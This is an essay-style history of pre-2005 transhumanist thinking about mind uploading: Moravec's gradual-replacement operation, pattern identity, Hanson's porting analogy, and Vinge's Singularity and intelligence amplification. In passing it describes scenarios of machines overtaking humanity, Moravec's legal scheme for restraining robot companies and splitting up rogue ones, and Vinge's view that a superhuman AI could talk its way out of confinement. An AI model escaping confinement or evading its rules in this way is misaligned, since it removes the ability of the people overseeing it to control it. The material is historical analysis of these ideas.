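# Hopes for mind uploading among transhumanists and futurists before 2005

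## What was mind uploading, and who was writing about it before 2005?

Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer by modelling the working parts of that person's brain. Between the late 1970s and 2004, a small group of roboticists, science-fiction writers, economists and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology) treated it as a serious prospect, although the technology did not exist. Many of them also expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades and then pass it. Uploading was their answer to the worry about what would become of people after that, because people could move onto the same hardware and keep up.

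Some of the writers may have meant that answer as a safety proposal, arguing that human minds running on computers would be less dangerous than minds that programmers had invented. Others seem only to have thought that uploading was coming, or that it would be wonderful. Telling these positions apart requires careful definitions.

### Porting a mind and writing one

An *upload* is the running software mind that the process produces. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who was then moving into economics, explained how uploading differs from artificial intelligence by comparing it with porting software. Programmers who want an old program on a new type of computer can "port" it, translating it piece by piece. They need to know the language of the original, but not how the program works as a whole. They can instead write a new program that does the same job, but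 then they have to understand the job. In this comparison, uploading is porting a brain, and building *engineered AI*, the machine intelligence that programmers design or grow by training, is writing a new program.

So uploading could succeed while people were still largely ignorant of how thought works, which is why Hanson could imagine it arriving before human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, later spelled the point out: an emulator needs a database of low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, and scientists might collect all of that without learning how it adds up to intelligence. ("Whole brain emulation" is the later name for the same idea. Earlier writers also said "downloading" or "transmigration".)

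An upload could be safer than an engineered AI in one way, because it would start with the memories and motives of a particular person rather than whatever its makers managed to put there. But if people copied a mind to a computer without understanding it, they would find it harder to detect faults in it or predict what it would do at a thousand times its old speed.

A machine can resemble a brain without being an upload. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec contrasted the slow work of imitating nervous systems directly with the AI programmer's imitation of rational thought. A mind built on general principles taken from nerve tissue would still be an engineered AI, because it would not contain an existing person's mind.

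### What it would take

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) broke uploading into steps that require a scan of the brain, a model of its small parts, and a computer powerful enough to run the whole model.

The scan has to record how the brain's cells connect and what state they are in. One way is to freeze a brain, cut it into thin layers and put each layer under a microscope. This is a *destructive scan*, and Chalmers (2014) reported in *Mind Uploading* that many people expected it to be the first method to work. The main alternative is *gradual replacement*, in which a surgeon or a swarm of tiny machines swaps small parts of a living brain for simulations, one after another. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such an operation in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), with clumps of about 100 neurons replaced while the patient stays awake.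 Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that gradual replacement would come first, since anyone able to scan and wire into a living brain could more easily take a dead one apart.

The choice of method may matter a great deal to the person being uploaded. Chalmers pointed out that, on one view of personal identity, a destructive scan kills the person and leaves behind something like a digital twin. Moravec came to believe that a person is the pattern in the brain and so survives uploading.

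The second requirement is a model of the brain's parts. By parts, Hanson meant units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours. If the model of each unit is good enough, the assembled model should respond to a given input much as the original brain would. Hanson argued that such models must exist, because the relevant physics is finite and local and because brain states survive small disturbances, though he allowed that they might be hard to find. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that exotic quantum effects play a part in the brain, but Hanson thought he was very unlikely to be right. When he addressed whether an upload would feel anything, Hanson said that it would have to act as if it did, and that many people would therefore believe it did.

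Hanson's working assumption was that running one mind at ordinary speed would take 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second and about as many bits of fast memory. Moravec had complained in 1978 that the machines in his laboratory were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing. But computer hardware was improving steadily, and these writers based most of their predicted dates on that trend.

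A mind that runs as software, unlike one in a brain, can also be sped up, backed up or transmitted. Even sympathetic readers did not find this obvious. In September 1996 Dan Clemmensen, a subscriber to the Extropians mailing list, wrote that he had always thought of an upload as the digital continuation of a "meat" personality, and could not see why uploads should multiply faster than anyone else. Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: The Poor Masses* that uploads would be easy to copy because they would be digital.

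### Vinge's two terms, and two neighbouring technologies

Two more terms come from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. *Intelligence amplification* (IA) means raising human intelligence through tools, networks, interfaces or biology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) contrasted it with AI and gave examples ranging from human-computer teams at chess tournaments to direct links into the brain.

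Vinge used the term *Singularity* for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes control of events. He thought progress would then be too fast for any existing model of the future to predict, and said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge opened his essay with four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, computer networks that do so, intimate human-computer interfaces, and improvements to the biological brain. Uploading is not among them. Like intelligence amplification (IA), though, it starts with existing people, who become the successors. This report calls any such path a *human-continuous route*. A writer could favour either uploading or IA without having a view on the other.

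Cryonics is the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It comes up often in these texts because a frozen brain could be scanned later, and Hanson thought that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients if the law made it easier to get permission to dissect them. Molecular nanotechnology, the atom-by-atom construction that the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in 1986, comes up because it was expected to provide the tools that uploading lacked. These were devices that could take a brain apart and computers small enough to run the copy. Cryonics (1998), a magazine of the cryonics organisation Alcor, expected such devices to repair frozen brains.

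### The people and where they met

Moravec wrote his 1978 essay at Stanford, where he worked on computer vision. His book *Mind Children* (1988) brought a technical account of uploading to general readers, and by the time of *The Universal Robot* (1991) he was at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. Vinge taught in the mathematics department of San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He said that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly kept running into a future they could not describe, and he thought that writing fiction had given him early notice of this problem.

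The *Extropians* gathered around Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California and changed his name from Max O'Connor. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy*, whose title was meant as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More and his colleagues later founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to Bostrom and in 1990 according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The Observer (1995) found "computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists, and libertarians" at one of their gatherings in Los Angeles. Their interests extended beyond uploading. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) listed life extension, smart drugs, electronic money, space settlement and the abolition of income tax. He named the Extropians e-mail list, founded in 1991, as the institute's most popular service.

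Hanson was a regular on that list. He had already written about uploads in 1992, in a message sent from a NASA address to a nanotechnology newsgroup, and *Lillipution Uploads* (1992) opens by admitting that many people find the idea repellent. *Extropy* published his longer essay two years later. In its acknowledgements he thanks Moravec, More and Vinge, among others, and says that many of the discussions behind it took place on the Extropians list. The magazine's second issue had carried a review of *Mind Children*, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki index of its contents, and a 1993 issue printed an article by Moravec. These people read one another's drafts, so agreement between two of them often reflects a single shared argument and should not count as two independent judgements.

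Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, reached a much larger audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by Kurzweil's and Moravec's writing and responded with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He called for *relinquishment*, which meant giving up research into technologies too dangerous to have.

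The other challenge came from an insider, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young contributor to the Extropians list. In September 1999 he posted *History of ExI and Foresight?*, in which he asked how the founders of the Extropy Institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute had found their money and volunteers, and added that readers could surely guess why he wanted to know. The next year he co-founded an AI institute. He then started a mailing list, SL4, where much of the discussion was about how to design an AI that would be benevolent and stay so.

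### A short chronology

Sandberg and Bostrom traced the idea of mind uploading to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who suggested in 1929 that people could replace brain cells with synthetic parts without interrupting their consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's central computer stores its citizens' minds between lives. The related idea of runaway machine intelligence dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion".

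| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Moravec describes the transfer of a conscious mind from brain to computer |
| 1983 | Vinge writes in the magazine *Omni* about the approach of superhuman intelligence |
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, on molecular nanotechnology |
| 1988 | Moravec publishes *Mind Children*; the first issue of *Extropy* appears |
| 1989 | Ralph Merkle, at the Xerox PARC laboratory, predicts a complete map of a brain's connections within a few decades |
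| 1991 | The Extropians mailing list opens |
| 1993 | Vinge presents his Singularity essay at a symposium that NASA sponsors |
| 1994 | Hanson publishes "If Uploads Come First"; the Extropians hold their first conference |
| 1998 | Nick Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 1999 | Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* |
| 2000 | Joy calls for relinquishment |
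| 2001 | Yudkowsky sets out a programme for "Friendly AI" |
| 2004 | Kurzweil and More are both keynote speakers at the Vital Progress Summit, held online |

By 2004, the argument had moved into public policy. According to Extropy Institute's *Support our future*, the organisers of that year's summit wanted a statement to counter *Beyond Therapy*, a report on human enhancement by the US President's Council on Bioethics.

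### Desirable, inevitable, safer

These writers called uploading *desirable*, *inevitable*, or *safer*, sometimes making more than one of these claims on the same page. *Desirable* means that people would be better off for it, *inevitable* means that attempts to prevent it would fail, and *safer* means that a future that begins with uploads runs less risk of disaster than one that begins with engineered AI. Someone could want immortality in a computer and still think that uploading would make the world more dangerous, or could expect uploading and dread it.

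A stated wish for uploading, or a request that others speed it up, is good evidence that a writer thought it desirable. Hanson, for example, asked people in technology to help speed up its development. A list of benefits is weaker evidence, though a writer who lists them enthusiastically probably wants uploading.

Predicting a date for a technology is not the same as calling it inevitable, because people also forecast things they think somebody could stop. A writer who claims inevitability has to explain why refusing the technology would not work. Vinge did this for superhuman intelligence in general, arguing that automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that a country that bans it only lets another get there first. Hanson made much the same argument about uploads in particular, and thought that without a world government a ban would only delay them. His forecast still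 depended on the assumption that designing an AI from scratch is very hard.

The claim that uploading is safer needs the most support. It requires a comparison with engineered AI and a reason based on the upload's human origin, such as the motives it inherits. A recommendation that nobody build a powerful AI until people have uploaded would be better still. Several passages come close to meeting these requirements, but none does. Hanson warned that delay would make the arrival of uploads more sudden and so raise the risk of military and social instability, but he was comparing early uploading with late uploading. When he considered whether uploads might revolt, he advised treating them as full members of society, and added in a footnote that a similar argument applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. Moravec in 1978 expected machines to outclass people "regardless of how benevolent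 these machines are made", so the problem he meant uploading to solve was obsolescence, which even friendly machines would cause. Vinge did address safety directly, but he was writing about IA. He had hoped it would offer some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity, but after reviewing his proposals he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options.

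## Why did Moravec think people would have to become machines?

Moravec expected that intelligent machines would soon outcompete people by doing everything people do, better and more cheaply. He offered uploading to anyone who did not want to miss what came next. He kept to his forecast about machines from 1978 until the end of the century, but his interest in uploading as a remedy faded.

### A competition people would lose

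In the 1978 essay that introduced the brain operation, Moravec argued that a machine no smarter than a person would still be cheaper to build and maintain, so anyone with a fixed budget could put more of them to work. It would never tire, and its designers could adapt it to places where keeping people alive is very expensive. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he compared the Apollo project, which put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, with Viking, which landed machines on Mars for one billion. Machines could also engineer their own successors, making each generation smarter and cheaper than the last. Societies with more machines per person would expand faster, and in the long run he expected the ratio of people to machines to approach zero.

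Moravec thought that even benevolent machines would threaten human existence, because they would live in the same "ecological niche" as people.

Moravec also asked why any sane person would not try to delay this change, and answered that societies compete too. If the United States alone stopped developing technology, he argued, it would soon fall to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. If all of humanity stopped, a deadly virus, an asteroid or a change in the Sun would sooner or later destroy a species that had chosen to stay weak. The argument about rivals is stronger, because Moravec himself noted that bigger disasters happen less often. The threat of an asteroid is therefore a reason not to stop forever, but hardly a reason not to wait a century.

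Moravec's argument that intelligent machines were inevitable did not by itself give anyone a reason to upload. He thought the machines would take with them everything people consider important, including the information in human minds and genes, and could rebuild a human community if needed. He suggested that, since people die anyway and live on only through their children and their culture, they should be glad to see the culture thrive. He then offered uploading as another possibility for "the egomaniacs among us", who hoped to live for aeons and did not want to watch their own creations upstage them.

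Moravec was joking, but the motive was real, and he later stated it seriously. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, an essay from the 1980s, he called his proposals "real, highly desirable, possibilities". They were his solution to the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every area and shut them out of the interesting developments. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, he described long-lived humans staring stupidly at their machines as the machines explained their discoveries in baby-talk. Uploading would end this exclusion for each person who did it.

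Moravec considered two less drastic alternatives and rejected both. Genetic engineers might design better humans, but those humans would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and their neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second. Surgeons might move a human brain into a robot body, but the brain would be no more intelligent than before. In the space essay, Moravec also objected to genetic engineering because second-rate superhumans are "just as threatening as first rate ones, whatever they're made of", and he did not treat their human descent as making them less of a threat.

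### The operation

In Moravec's scenario, the patient lies awake, with only the skull numbed, beside a computer that has the power of a human brain but no program yet. A robot surgeon opens the skull and selects a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface. Its instruments measure the clump's structure and chemistry without damaging it. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that behaves as the clump does, and starts it on a small part of the computer. Fine wires from the edges of the clump give the program the same inputs as the living cells, and the patient and the surgeon check that its outputs are accurate.

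The surgeon then puts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. At first the relays change nothing, but when the patient presses a button, they disconnect the clump and connect the simulation in its place. The patient switches back and forth and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next one. Occasionally it combines several simulations into a single, more efficient program. When the whole brain is gone, the surgeon disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one. According to Moravec, the patient does not even lose their train of thought.

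Moravec put the brain at 40 billion neurons, or 400 million clumps, so a surgeon who dealt with one clump every second would need more than twelve years. The later version in *After Life* is quicker. The surgeon lays a hand packed with microscopic machinery on the surface of the brain, scans the top few millimetres and models that whole layer. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes in the hand override the nearby neurons and feed in the simulation's output. The hand then cuts the layer away, sinks a little deeper and repeats this until it reaches the brainstem. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. The patient experiences a moment of quiet and dark, then opens a new pair of eyes.

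The button is a weak test, though it makes the story persuasive. Someone who lost 100 neurons out of 40 billion would probably not notice, so the patient might report no difference even if the button just switched the clump off. Comparing the signals gives better evidence, but errors too small to see in one clump could add up over a whole brain. The patient's final report that all is well would also come from someone already thinking with the new hardware.

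Moravec had been using a simpler form of the argument since his schooldays. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt described Moravec arguing with a schoolmate who denied that a machine could be fully human. Moravec proposed replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked when the person would stop being human. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Hans Moravec*, he published this argument in *Mind Children* seven years before the philosopher David Chalmers published a similar one.

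### A scan, a mimic and a cable

Moravec offered other methods for people who disliked the idea of surgery. The simplest was to scan the brain in one pass, without opening the skull, and make a new person from the scan "While-U-Wait". Since the scan would leave the old body alive, he jokingly reminded readers to dispose of it properly.

Another method needed no scan. A person would wear a portable computer, perhaps built into spectacles. Its makers would have programmed it with what all human minds have in common, the wearer's genetic makeup and whatever was known of the wearer's life. It would watch and listen for years, and perhaps monitor brainwaves, until it could predict the wearer's every response and fool the wearer's friends on the telephone. When the wearer died, somebody would install the computer in a mechanical body, and it would carry on the dead person's life and responsibilities.

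The last of his own methods used the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had found that cutting it relieved some forms of epilepsy with surprisingly few side effects, though careful experiments did reveal some. A patient who read the word "brush" could pick out the brush at once with the right hand, but the left hand wandered from object to object, because the left half of the brain handles language and could no longer pass the word to the right half. Moravec concluded that the two halves work independently and use the bundle to exchange requests. He proposed that a surgeon could cut it and run a cable from both ends to a computer. The computer would at first pass the messages along and analyze them. Later it would insert its own messages, and as the brain failed with age it would take over the lost functions, until the mind was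 in the machine. He credited an even gentler method to Vinge's novel *True Names*, where an old woman replaces her failing abilities with programs.

The methods Moravec presented as styles of the same transfer copy different things. The surgeon and the scanner model the parts of a brain. The spectacles start from a general program for being human and learn from behaviour, so they are closer to an engineered AI trained to imitate one person than to an upload. The computer on the callosum is somewhere between, since it learns from signals inside the head. A mimic could convince everyone who spoke to it by telephone and still have quite different reasons for what it did. Moravec did not discuss this possibility, though it would matter a great deal to anyone who hoped that a machine of human origin would keep human motives.

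### Would the copy be you?

Many people's first objection is that the resulting machine would be somebody else. As Moravec fairly described it, people who make this objection accept that the copy would behave exactly like the original and think of itself as the original, but they call it a self-deluded impostor. If the copying destroys the original, they say, then the original has died, even if the copy goes on to enjoy itself.

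Moravec traced the objection to an assumption he called *body identity*, that a person is the stuff of a particular body and survives only while that stuff continues. His own view, *pattern identity*, was that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it, and that "the rest is mere jelly".

Moravec defended pattern identity with an imaginary machine. A fax machine scans a photograph and sends the result down a wire to produce a duplicate at the other end. A matter transmitter would do the same for solid objects, identifying their atoms one at a time and knocking each out of place, while a receiver built the duplicate from a local supply of atoms. If a person steps into the transmitter while the receiver is off, the person dies. Believers in body identity think the person dies even if the receiver is on, which makes the transmitter an execution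 device. Believers in pattern identity think the person travels down the beam and arrives in a body made of different atoms. With two receivers, two people walk out, and Moravec held that both are the original person.

To make this sound less odd, Moravec compared a person to the message "I am not jelly". He typed it, and it passed through his computer and a lot of wire and ended up in many printed books. He thought it most useful to count all these copies as one message, which survives until the last copy is lost and nobody remembers it well enough to reconstruct it. Only a significant change, such as "I am not peanut butter", makes a second message.

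Moravec thought people were processes as well as patterns, however, so two running copies of a person would gradually become different. If someone kills one copy at the instant of arrival, he thought, the transmitted person still exists in the other. If someone kills one after both have lived for a year, that is the murder of a unique human being. He could not say exactly when between those two points a new person begins, and compared the question with asking when a fetus becomes a person. He took practical comfort from this view, because someone who died with a recent backup would lose only the time since it was made.

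The comparison works for messages, but a person, unlike a message, has a stake in which copy survives, and the objector fears what will happen to one of them. Moravec would not mourn the duplicate killed on arrival because everything it might have done or thought is still possible through its twin. That reasoning addresses what the world would lose but leaves open what the person in the transmitter should expect.

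Moravec's one-pass scan makes the difficulty clearer. If the customer got up from the chair after the machine made the copy and was shot a minute later, Moravec's rule implies that the customer would lose only about a minute of experience. Few people in that position would agree. Moravec expected this reaction and attributed it to an "evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past", like fear of flying. But evolution would have given people the same fear if body identity were true, so the fear's origin does not support either view.

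The slow operation is easier to defend than the scan. Someone who believes that a person is an unbroken stream of consciousness could accept the operation, because it never produces two beings who could each be the patient, and still refuse the scan. A strict believer in body identity would have to refuse both.

Moravec went much further than the surgery required. Mathematicians can replace a long calculation with a short one that gives the same answer, as the young Gauss did when he added the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them off. Moravec argued that if a programmer transformed a simulated person this way, the person would remain intact, even though nobody could find the old parts in the new program. He then wondered whether a person's future experiences might already be implicit in a written description of that person, so that no computer would need to run it. He said he was not prepared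 to take the idea further. This leaves a problem, because if the description is enough by itself, nobody has any reason to have the operation.

### What happens to "you" afterwards

Even if readers accept pattern identity, the uploaded person does not survive long in Moravec's future. The new mind has a speed control, and the patient turns it up a thousandfold, which makes a month feel like almost a century. Moravec expected boredom to become crippling, so one of the first things the upload would do is edit its own program to delay it. Longer trains of thought would then need more short-term memory, and further changes would follow. In his 1991 version of the story, Moravec comments "That's life" after the patient's old friends complain that the upload has become more like the machines than the human it once was.

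Merging memories would change people more. Two copies of one person who had led separate lives could combine their memories, each labelled with the body it came from. If that worked, two different people could do the same, choosing which memories to share, and Moravec thought this would be a superior form of communication. No mind could hold all of civilisation's knowledge, and other people's skills would often be better than one's own, so the incentive to swap would be overwhelming. In time a person would remember mostly other people's experiences. In 1978 Moravec foresaw a "gradual erosion of individuality", and in *Dualism Through Reductionism* he concluded that the concept of "you" would become fuzzy and give way to larger, communal egos. He expected dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid to take part as well.

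That leaves very little human continuity, even by his own test. If changing jelly to peanut butter makes a new message, then exchanging most of one's memories surely makes a new person. Moravec acknowledged this, and pointed out that people already pick up skills and attitudes from others throughout their lives and that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. He thought an immortal could hope only for limited continuity over the short run, because it would have to keep changing in ways it had not chosen to survive against ever better competitors. He therefore wrote that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry the human heritage forward alone or in partnership with transcribed people, because after long enough nobody could tell the results apart.

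Moravec's 1995 essay *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, which develops an argument from his earlier *Pigs in Cyberspace*, describes an uploaded human trying to earn a living among AIs in a crowded network. The human mind needs the illusion of a body to stay sane, and has to turn every transaction into something it can picture, such as a book or a treasure chest. Moravec compared such a mind to a deep-sea diver plodding through a troupe of acrobatic dolphins. To stay solvent, the mind drops the unnecessary scenery, then buys programs from the AIs to replace its mental processes. After enough purchases, the result is a bodiless mind that "will have become an AI".

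The critic John Filiss, in *Uploading*, quoted an earlier form of this passage and remarked, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." Moravec had not strictly contradicted himself, since he claimed only that a person survives while the pattern does, and here the pattern is replaced bit by bit. But Filiss had found the weakness in uploading as a remedy. People would upload to keep up, and keeping up would gradually remove whatever made them human. Anyone who hoped that human motives would make uploads safer would face the same problem, since an upload could trade those motives away too.

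### Robots as the heirs

From the beginning, Moravec expected machines to inherit the universe, so his later enthusiasm for robot heirs was not a change of mind. Organism.earth's collection of Moravec quotations includes his prediction of a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In the 1990s he changed the role he gave to uploading. In his 1978 account, uploading had led to the climax, a single mind made from all the life on Earth. In 1991 he turned to uploading only after predicting that robots would take over every essential task and expand into space, while meek humans would inherit an Earth that had become a nature preserve. He then offered uploading as an option for those on the preserve who found this disappointing.

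By then he was calling intelligent machines the children of our minds. He was confident in them because, he wrote, they were growing up among people, learning human skills, sharing human goals and being shaped by human values. He told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and that they would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Platt also collected reactions from Moravec's critics. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and Roger Penrose had twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific".

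In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot* (1999), Moravec recommended that people give their mind children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In the meantime, he planned for taxes on robot industries to fund a comfortable retirement for humanity. Uploading remained an option, and according to the publisher's summary of *Robot*, many of our descendants will choose it and become "ex humans".

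If robots absorbed human values by growing up in human society, there would be little reason to prefer an upload for safety. But the analogy with children is doubtful, because a child has its parents' kind of brain as well as their instruction, while a robot would have only what its designers and training had put there. Moravec's own forecast adds to the doubt, because he expected robot companies that lost their parent firms to run wild in space and rewrite themselves with no human voters to direct them.

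### Laws for robots, exile for ex-humans

Moravec thought about how to keep powerful minds under control, though most of his ideas concerned robots. By 1994, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he had worked out a scheme based on companies run entirely by robots. Each company would have vast planning powers, but much simpler modules would decide which outcomes counted as desirable. Human voters would require the builders to write the law into those modules, perhaps all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions and weightings to settle conflicts. Such a company would have no desire to cheat, but it might still find creative readings of the rules, so Moravec allowed for a period of tuning. Because accident or malice could still produce a rogue company, he added clauses that would make the law-abiding companies join forces against it, and others that would split up any company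 that grew too large.

Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that designing these machines and the laws governing them would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

Uploaded people do not fit into this scheme, because corporate law does not bind humans. Moravec warned that a human who turned into a robot able to extend itself without limit could become "something seriously dangerous". He had explained why earlier, when he discussed whether robots would accept their servitude. Keeping a human in bondage takes force and constant vigilance, because the master has to work against inherited needs and motives, but an engineer can build a robot that enjoys the role. An upload's human motives are therefore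 a drawback, because nobody chose them with safety in mind.

Moravec saw problems with both banning the transformation into machines and allowing it freely. Under a ban, some people would undergo it in secret, and there could be very ugly confrontations when the authorities found them. Without restrictions, transformed humans with great power and little accountability might badly damage the planet, intentionally or not. His compromise was to let people improve their biology within broad human limits, but require anyone who wanted robotic conversion to give up legal standing as a human being. They would lose police protection, a subsidised income and the vote, and would have to leave Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to set up a homestead in space, and complete freedom there. Moravec thought voters might let a person hedge by leaving one copy behind, altered so that it preferred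 to stay.

Moravec expected the ex-humans to meet the orphaned companies in space, and he called both "Exes." He came close to claiming that human origin makes a mind safer when he wrote that ex-humans would probably remain decent, and asked why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. But in the same sentence he predicted that ex-companies would keep much of the law their builders had given them. He went on to argue that immortals do better with a good reputation, a reason for decency that applies equally to both. He also expected the two kinds to swap design tips until their different origins were hard to see.

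Moravec called uploading highly desirable and the development of intelligent machines inevitable in the near term, barring cataclysms. He thought some people would choose to upload and that a ban would not stop them. In these writings he never called uploads safer than robots. When he compared the dangers on Earth, he trusted law-abiding robots but would have made transformed humans leave the planet.

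Moravec did not expect even the robots' laws to hold for long. In July 1993 Hanson complained on the Extropians list that Moravec had combined a peaceful, socialist Earth with dog-eat-dog competition in space because he was torn between two visions of the future. Moravec replied in Extropians Digest (1993) that in the easiest future, robots take over as soon as they can and "biology is a dead duck". His own plan would hold off the takeover a little longer, in one place, with some deft engineering of robots and society.

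## Did Vinge think a human-based path would be safer than AI?

In 1993 Vernor Vinge hoped to show that superhuman minds developed from people would be safer than machines built from scratch. He could not, and instead gave reasons why human origin might make a powerful mind more dangerous. He was writing about intelligence amplification and did not discuss uploading, but an upload would carry over a whole human brain, so his doubts apply to it at least as strongly.

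### An event nobody could call off

In his Singularity essay, Vinge asked whether people could avoid creating superhuman intelligence and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive. He based his range of dates, 2005 to 2030, mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He named specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such things within thirty years.

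Vinge drew on evolution to explain why he expected a sudden change. Natural selection can test a design only by letting creatures live or die. People can work through "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations on much faster hardware would gain a comparable lead over people, and could use it to create still better minds. Vinge thought the start might surprise even the researchers who caused it, as they adjusted a few settings on a model that had never shown any sign of waking up.

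Vinge acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right that machines cannot think, or a single neuron might do far more computing than most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines believed. In either case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work.

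If the Singularity was possible, Vinge thought it was certain, because competition would defeat any ban, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". That is the hardest case for his argument, because governments that all feared the same thing would have a reason to police one another, and he did not discuss whether they could. He also doubted that confinement or built-in rules would hold, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it could talk its way out, and competitors would prefer machines without the restrictions.

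Vinge said that people were still free to set the Singularity's initial conditions in ways that would make the outcome less hostile to them. He compared it to an avalanche, which something small sets off, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. He considered human extinction possible and thought there might be worse outcomes. Superhuman minds might keep human-level ones as components, some of them only to process signals, and those components might be the closest thing left to people.

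### The easier road

Vinge proposed intelligence amplification (IA) as a better starting point. He thought it was already under way, mostly without its developers realising. In his view, any improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on was a small gain over natural intelligence. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test.

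He also thought that IA would very likely reach superhuman intelligence more easily than pure AI. Improving a human being starts with a mind in which the hardest problems are already solved, whereas an AI programmer has to work out what a human mind is and then build a machine that matches it. A year later, Hanson also argued for uploading partly on the grounds that it did not require understanding thought. Vinge did not want anyone to neglect AI or cut its funding, because he expected each field to help the other.

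Some of his proposals were modest, such as decision support systems in which the user guides the program as much as it advises the user. He thought the Internet was developing faster than anything else on his list and might bring on the Singularity first. He also thought the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a network of discussion groups where the people who ran those systems helped one another.

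Other proposals involved surgery. A link into the brain that carried only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to communicate through menus. A link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely, and scientists would first have to understand the fine structure of the visual system. Adding to the brain's existing pathways instead of using them would be far harder. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. IA no longer looks so easy here, because an interface that gives a brain new abilities, unlike a better search tool, may require a good deal of theory about the brain.

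Vinge left uploading off his list of routes to superhuman intelligence, so he belongs among the defenders of the broader human-based path. He knew of uploading, since he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*, which discusses it, for its hardware estimates.

In the essay, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a single human insight. In 1998 Nick Bostrom suggested that the first superintelligences might be uploads if AI software proved very hard to write, and Hanson told the Extropians list that Vinge had disavowed this idea. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998) replied that he did not think he had written it off. He said uploading had the special virtue of avoiding most people's arguments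 that machine intelligence is impossible, but in its most conservative form it gave only weak superhumanity. Such uploads would think faster, might never die, and would look superhuman from outside, but they would not become much greater in themselves.

### Looking for the safer path

After listing his projects, Vinge returned to the hope that some version of IA would be clearly safer. IA was appealing because it would let people take part in whatever came next. But when he reviewed his own suggestions, he found some of them a little frightening.

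One of Vinge's worries was that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He credited this point to an informal reviewer in the version he gave to NASA, but made it in his own voice in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the shorter version he published in *Whole Earth Review*. Sharing IA with everyone did not remove the problem, because an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity might also strike people as a nightmare.

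Vinge also worried about human nature. He wrote that millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, though much of this deadliness might be unnecessary in the modern world, where losers copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. A mind built from scratch would not have to inherit this inclination, and he thought it might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

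The prospect of a sinister elite is an objection to giving IA to only a few people, and a company or army with its own superhuman AI might be just as sinister. The point about evolved hostility does favour engineered minds over human-based ones. But Vinge said only that a newly built mind "might possibly" be more benign, and he did not propose a way to make it so. He had already argued that competition would favour machines without strict rules. The builders of the first superhuman AI would have the same inherited hostility as everyone else, and by his account they would be in a race.

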